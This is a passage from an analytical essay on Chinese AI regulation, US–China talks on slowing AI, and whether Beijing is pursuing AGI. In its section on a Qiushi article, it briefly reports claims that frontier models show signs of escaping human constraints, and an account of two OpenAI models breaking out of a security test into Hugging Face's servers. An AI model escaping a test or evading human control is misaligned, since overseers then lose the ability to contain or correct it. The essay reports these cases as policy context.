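| Since early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Labeling rules, travel limits on some DeepSeek staff |

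If they are right, American racing could make Chinese AI less regulated, because Chinese leaders will relax their rules if they fear that they are losing.

Three completed periods are not much evidence for a theory, however. The first suggests that technological confidence matters more than growth, because the economy was healthy and Beijing still regulated very little, but there may also have been less AI to regulate then. The theory also doesn't easily explain 2026. American companies have regained ground and the Chinese economy was weak when Singer and Sheehan wrote, yet China has kept adding rules. Its leaders may still feel confident, or they may now have reasons to regulate that don't depend on confidence.

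### Did regulation hold China back?

Sheehan made his argument about competitiveness in June 2026, the day after President Trump signed a weaker version of the AI order he had postponed. The order set up voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before release, which is far less than China requires. When the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, China's best models were far behind and looked likely to fall further. By early 2025, DeepSeek was shaking Silicon Valley's confidence.

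Sheehan credits this to China's researchers and large technology companies, not to regulation, and says talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy. But he thinks the way China regulates helped keep the burden of regulation low. China issues narrow rules quickly, revises them often and leaves many details to technical standards that companies help to write. Regulators also learned as they went. At their first meetings with AI companies in 2022, they understood so little that company staff had to explain their algorithms with metaphors.

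This shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still catch up. But nobody knows how well Chinese companies would have done without the rules, which led some firms to abandon generative AI. China was also behind, so it could learn from foreign models while its own waited for approval.

The American recovery since then fits Sheehan's view that capital and compute matter most, but a hawk could equally credit lighter regulation. The two countries' approaches to regulation have also become less different. After the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos became clear, the White House created what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls a de facto preapproval system for frontier models.

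A bigger difficulty is that the Chinese rules mostly govern what companies offer to the public. They impose requirements on training data, but the main rules don't limit how powerful a model a lab may train or how soon it may start on the next one. So China's experience is good evidence that the United States could require testing before release and stay competitive, but much weaker evidence about the kind of slowdown Amodei wants, which would hold back development itself.

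Most of the rules also aim at political control rather than preventing catastrophe. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, while Chinese officials debate control versus speed. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) cites an essay that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that September on six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with political security, warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but not slower development.

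China does have people who work on catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework with "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, and the CAC's latest governance framework recognizes that humans could lose control of AI. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for great attention to AI's risks. But Lee thinks the people working on these risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries, and that Chinese developers worry more about their models giving a banned answer than about a distant disaster.

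The claim that China develops AI without restraint is therefore false, but it is true that China has not yet restrained the development of more powerful models for safety's sake.

### Would China agree to slow down?

China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September essay "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom the newspaper consulted, complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while trying to cut off its chips (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

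Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) point out in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that this criticism was mostly about how Amodei described China and barely touched on slowing down. Amodei's essay combined a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, and Sheehan and Zhuang think the Party will always respond to the attack. Even the *Global Times* accepted that the danger is shared. Chen (2026) argued there, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that naming a winner would not make AI's risks go away.

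Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism, which they distinguish from rejection. The distinction matters because a better proposal could win over a skeptic. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown would work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told the two researchers that they were increasingly worried about the risks of frontier AI and interested in slowing down as one response. Still, private remarks by policy experts are weak evidence of what Xi would accept.

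Some people inside Chinese labs feel as trapped as their American counterparts. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu made the American argument for racing with the countries reversed. He wrote in September that if he stopped working, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said in a blog post, which Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI widely.

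Neither government has agreed to slow down. Before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, Lee reports. But the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. After they met again in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails", but *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting gives little detail. That same week, the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for a slowdown either.

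Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, so he proposes a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its AI safer for its own sake and tells the other something about how. They could compare tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Some of this knowledge might also help a rival build stronger models, so Sheehan would share only methods that improve safety much more than capability. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises. Detailed conversations would show whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk, which is useful to know even if it doesn't prove they will act.

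Even this could be hard to arrange. When the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, the Chinese sent a delegation more focused on foreign affairs, and the talks stalled. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for chips. His plan also doesn't directly address the speed of development, and he admits it may not be enough.

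## Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Hawks and skeptics disagree most directly about the second step of the race argument, that China is racing to AGI. In that claim, "China" can mean the Communist Party's leaders, the ministries and local governments that pay for research, or the companies that build the models, and these groups don't all want the same thing. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate on the question in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". Its writers thought the Skeptic had the better case, especially on government policy, but they criticized the question because it "assumes a monolith where none exists".

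### What the leadership says

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng), can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is any system that handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT already could in 2022. An English translator has to pick one meaning, though the Chinese official who used the term may not have.

The State Council's 2017 AI plan uses the term AGI once, in a line about research on mathematical models and theories. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, treats this as a passing mention. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats it as the start of a national effort to build AGI, but one item in a list of research topics is weak evidence of such an effort.

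In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of 通用人工智能. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, later explained the term by contrasting it with "specialized AI", which performs only set tasks. Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both conclude that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. But the article also called it "strong AI" and described a system that draws inferences as a person does and solves unfamiliar problems creatively, which is close to most definitions of AGI. The Skeptic's better argument is that the newspaper described the technology as still in its early stages, so its readers had no reason to expect AGI soon.

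Xi Jinping did not mention AGI when he led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, according to Chan. He did urge his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation calls this a tacit endorsement of AGI because it came just after DeepSeek's success, but Xi could have said the same about AI in factories. The AI+ initiative that August did not directly refer to AGI either. Jamestown counts the initiative's targets for AI agents and devices as "applied AGI", which is a very broad use of the term.

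The skeptics' reading became harder to defend in March 2026, a month after Chan published his essay. China's 15th Five-Year Plan promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation used by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The plan's next sentence is about "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型), and Qian argues that the drafters would not have used both terms if they meant the same thing. This is the clearest evidence that AGI proper is now a national goal of some kind. But a promise to "explore" is modest, and Qian notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Beijing's city government had also already promised in 2023 to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能.

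Chinese state media now use the term in its stronger sense. That November, Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a center under the industry ministry, published an essay in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* titled *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?") (范, 2026). Fan put the English letters "AGI" beside the Chinese term and concluded that society does need AGI, but only if people can trace and constrain what the system does. *People's Daily* had earlier interviewed the scientist Zeng Yi about the dangers of superintelligence, and China Daily carried the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

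### The *Qiushi* warning

The most striking official text is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), published on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), it added, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

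According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others may see it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as "intelligence burst" rather than "intelligence explosion". The rest of the article supports the stronger translation, because the author also writes that advanced AI agents are beginning to show continuous self-evolution.

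But the warning is only one sentence in a long article. Most of the rest is about poor countries' lack of AI, slow international rulemaking and American export controls. 青原 wants governments to start by cooperating on uncontroversial matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and to leave industry room to experiment. These are odd priorities for someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon.

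Still, the sentence was deliberate. The journal's website repeated it eleven days later in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version of the article. In July the site had also published 钟 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), about two OpenAI models that had broken out of a security test and into the servers of the company Hugging Face. 钟 described a growing view that loss of control is a real risk, but blamed it partly on lax American policy and rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI. Other officials have different fears. Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that the essay on AI risks published in September by China's minister of state security does not mention human extinction.

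ChinaTalk's Believer argued that people who worry about AGI wiping out humanity must think AGI is possible. That seems right, so skeptics can no longer say that nobody near the top of the Party takes the idea seriously. But a government that fears AGI might race to build it or try to prevent it, and the article doesn't show which Beijing would choose.

### What the state funds

CSET argues that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" while spreading practical AI through its economy. It says the government is funding several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, AI modeled on the brain, hybrids that use brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other devices. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI, because the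 physical world supplies endless data.

The Jamestown Foundation calls AGI a "top-priority project" for the Party. Its best example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu founded in 2020 after returning from the University of California, Los Angeles. Beijing's city government and two national ministries back it, and its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software center in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI program with five branches, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Jamestown argues that the Party sees no conflict between this research and the AI+ initiative, since useful products pay for research that leads to better products.

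These programs show that Chinese governments fund research aimed at AGI, but not that AGI is a top priority. Jamestown's other examples include competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui for *applications* of 通用人工智能, where the term could easily mean general-purpose AI. Jamestown also cites a 2025 industry ministry meeting on "general large models", a term the Five-Year Plan treats separately from AGI.

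State funding for AGI also looks small. ChinaTalk's Skeptic pointed to an industry ministry funding round that named AGI as a focus, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The funded projects aimed to build data centers with 1,024 graphics chips each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Believer replied that the Bank of China had promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI. But that money also covers robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and state banks dislike funding speculative research.

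### Three tests of a sprint

In February 2026, Chan proposed judging whether Beijing is racing to AGI by what it does. If it were, he argued, it would import as many advanced chips as possible, bring computing power under central control and stop giving away its best models.

Beijing has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, even though Washington would allow more. This is good evidence against a sprint to AGI but weaker evidence against a longer race, because a government that expects Washington to cut off supplies again has good reason to build up its own industry first.

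**Central control of computing.** China still has no known national project that pools its best chips to train one model. It is building a national computing network, but Chan says this is a long-term project to make better use of scattered data centers, and he saw no sign of the state taking over those of Alibaba or Tencent. ChinaTalk's Skeptic similarly argued that the more than one million AI chips China was estimated to have added in 2024 could have filled several huge clusters, but went to many small ones, often underused. Even Huawei's fast-growing Horinger site is small by American standards.

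Chinese labs have kept publishing their best work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 are among the strongest Chinese models of 2026, and all three companies released the full weights, according to 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"). But publishing weights is also a sensible strategy for a country that is behind, since it attracts users and outside developers. Open releases would be better evidence about Beijing's aims if China took the lead.

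Beijing has also begun to prepare for a more closed policy. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, as ChinaTalk noted. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft therefore protects openness for now, but licensing would also let the government hold back a future model. This is the only test on which the evidence has shifted in the hawks' favor since February.

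Sheehan also argues that a government short of chips and racing to AGI would want them for training frontier models, and would not tell local officials to use them for applications. The AI+ initiative gives local officials roughly that instruction.

All of these tests are based on the assumption that China would reach AGI as American labs hope to, with large models and vast computing power. A state trying to build AGI through robots or brain-inspired AI might seem uninterested in AGI by every one of these measures, which is a real gap in the skeptics' case. But those approaches are mostly at the research stage, so they offer little support for the idea that China is only months behind on them.

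Nobody can rule out a secret project. Chan doubts that one exists because officials mention AGI openly, state institutes have it in their names, and Beijing lets company founders talk about it constantly. But Jamestown uses some of the same institutes as proof that AGI is central to state policy, so skeptics can't cite them as evidence against a secret project and then dismiss them as evidence of the state's ambitions. A better argument is that a secret program on the scale of the leading American labs would need huge numbers of scarce chips and large buildings with visible cooling equipment, though a smaller program would be much easier to hide.

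### What the companies want

Many Chinese AI companies say they want AGI. "Our destination is AGI", DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024, using the English letters. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed-door investor meeting in May 2026 showed that he was still devoted to building it. Moonshot's founder named the company after his "moonshot" mission to reach AGI. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), says the company began as an attempt to find out what AGI ultimately is.

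Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has been the most explicit about pursuing AGI. In a speech in the fall of 2025, he said that AGI was only a starting point and that AI would develop into a superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement". He has also made a commercial case for it, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a company that built AI able to do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

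Founders have reasons to exaggerate. Zhang spoke shortly before Zhipu went public, and AGI is a good story to tell investors. Not all of China's technology leaders tell that story. Baidu's Robin Li has said that today's best AI is far from AGI, and Huawei's Ren Zhengfei thinks China should focus on practical problems. But Liang also talked about AGI in private, where he had less need to impress the public, though investors were in the room. Chorzempa described himself to Thompson as "an outlier" for thinking Chinese firms are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. He said some labs talk on their earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement.

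Chinese researchers often imagine self-improvement differently from Americans, who usually think of software writing better software. Qian describes a Chinese version built around a robot. A model first learns from images and sound as well as text, then learns to predict how the physical world will respond to an action. It acts through a robot body, checks whether its prediction was right, and learns from the result before trying again. This loop would be much slower than one made only of software because robots have to move through the real world.

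Qian thinks this vision partly reflects China's resources. The country is short of chips but has many factories and a strong robotics industry, so its researchers have an incentive to favor theories of AGI in which robots matter more than chips. American labs have an incentive to favor theories in which chips matter more.

But Chinese labs are also working on the faster route. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, announced in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that it fed records of its own work back into training. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian notes that neither described this as recursive self-improvement, and warns that foreign analysts who search for American terms will miss such work.

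Since then, Chinese lab leaders have started to use the term. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither statement shows that a lab is close to having a model that trains itself.

Even Chinese researchers who aim for AGI often don't expect the first country to win everything. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, argued at a Beijing summit that once someone has shown a technology works, Chinese teams can quickly copy and sometimes surpass it, as they did with electric cars. If Chinese labs generally believe this, they can want AGI badly without feeling they must get there first.

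### Does Beijing's intent matter?

A hawk could accept most of the skeptics' case about Beijing and still oppose slowing down. Chinese labs came within months of the frontier without a state Manhattan Project, and they will presumably keep trying to build better models whatever Xi thinks about AGI. The labs' talent and chips matter more than the wording of a five-year plan for predicting when China will match a particular American model.

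State support would matter much more in a sprint to AGI. Chinese labs have far less money than American ones, and DeepSeek's Liang has complained that Chinese investors want quick profits. A government committed to AGI would probably narrow the gap if it imported every chip Washington allowed, took others from less important users, and gave them all to one or two labs.

Beijing's intent also affects whether an agreement is possible. The Party has far more power over its AI companies than Washington has over American ones. For example, it made Baidu wait months to release its chatbot. Leaders who see AGI as a distant research goal would give up little by restraining the labs that pursue it. But they might also see little reason to do so, so it matters whether the warning in *Qiushi* reflects the leadership's own view.

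Beijing's view of AGI could change. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit each new development into a story that ends in AGI, while China's leaders look at the evidence "without the conclusion in mind". Strong evidence could therefore persuade them, and American labs are the most likely to provide it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, said in December 2025 that he was glad China did not seem convinced about AGI, but he feared that if it became convinced late, it would have to take more dangerous steps to catch up.
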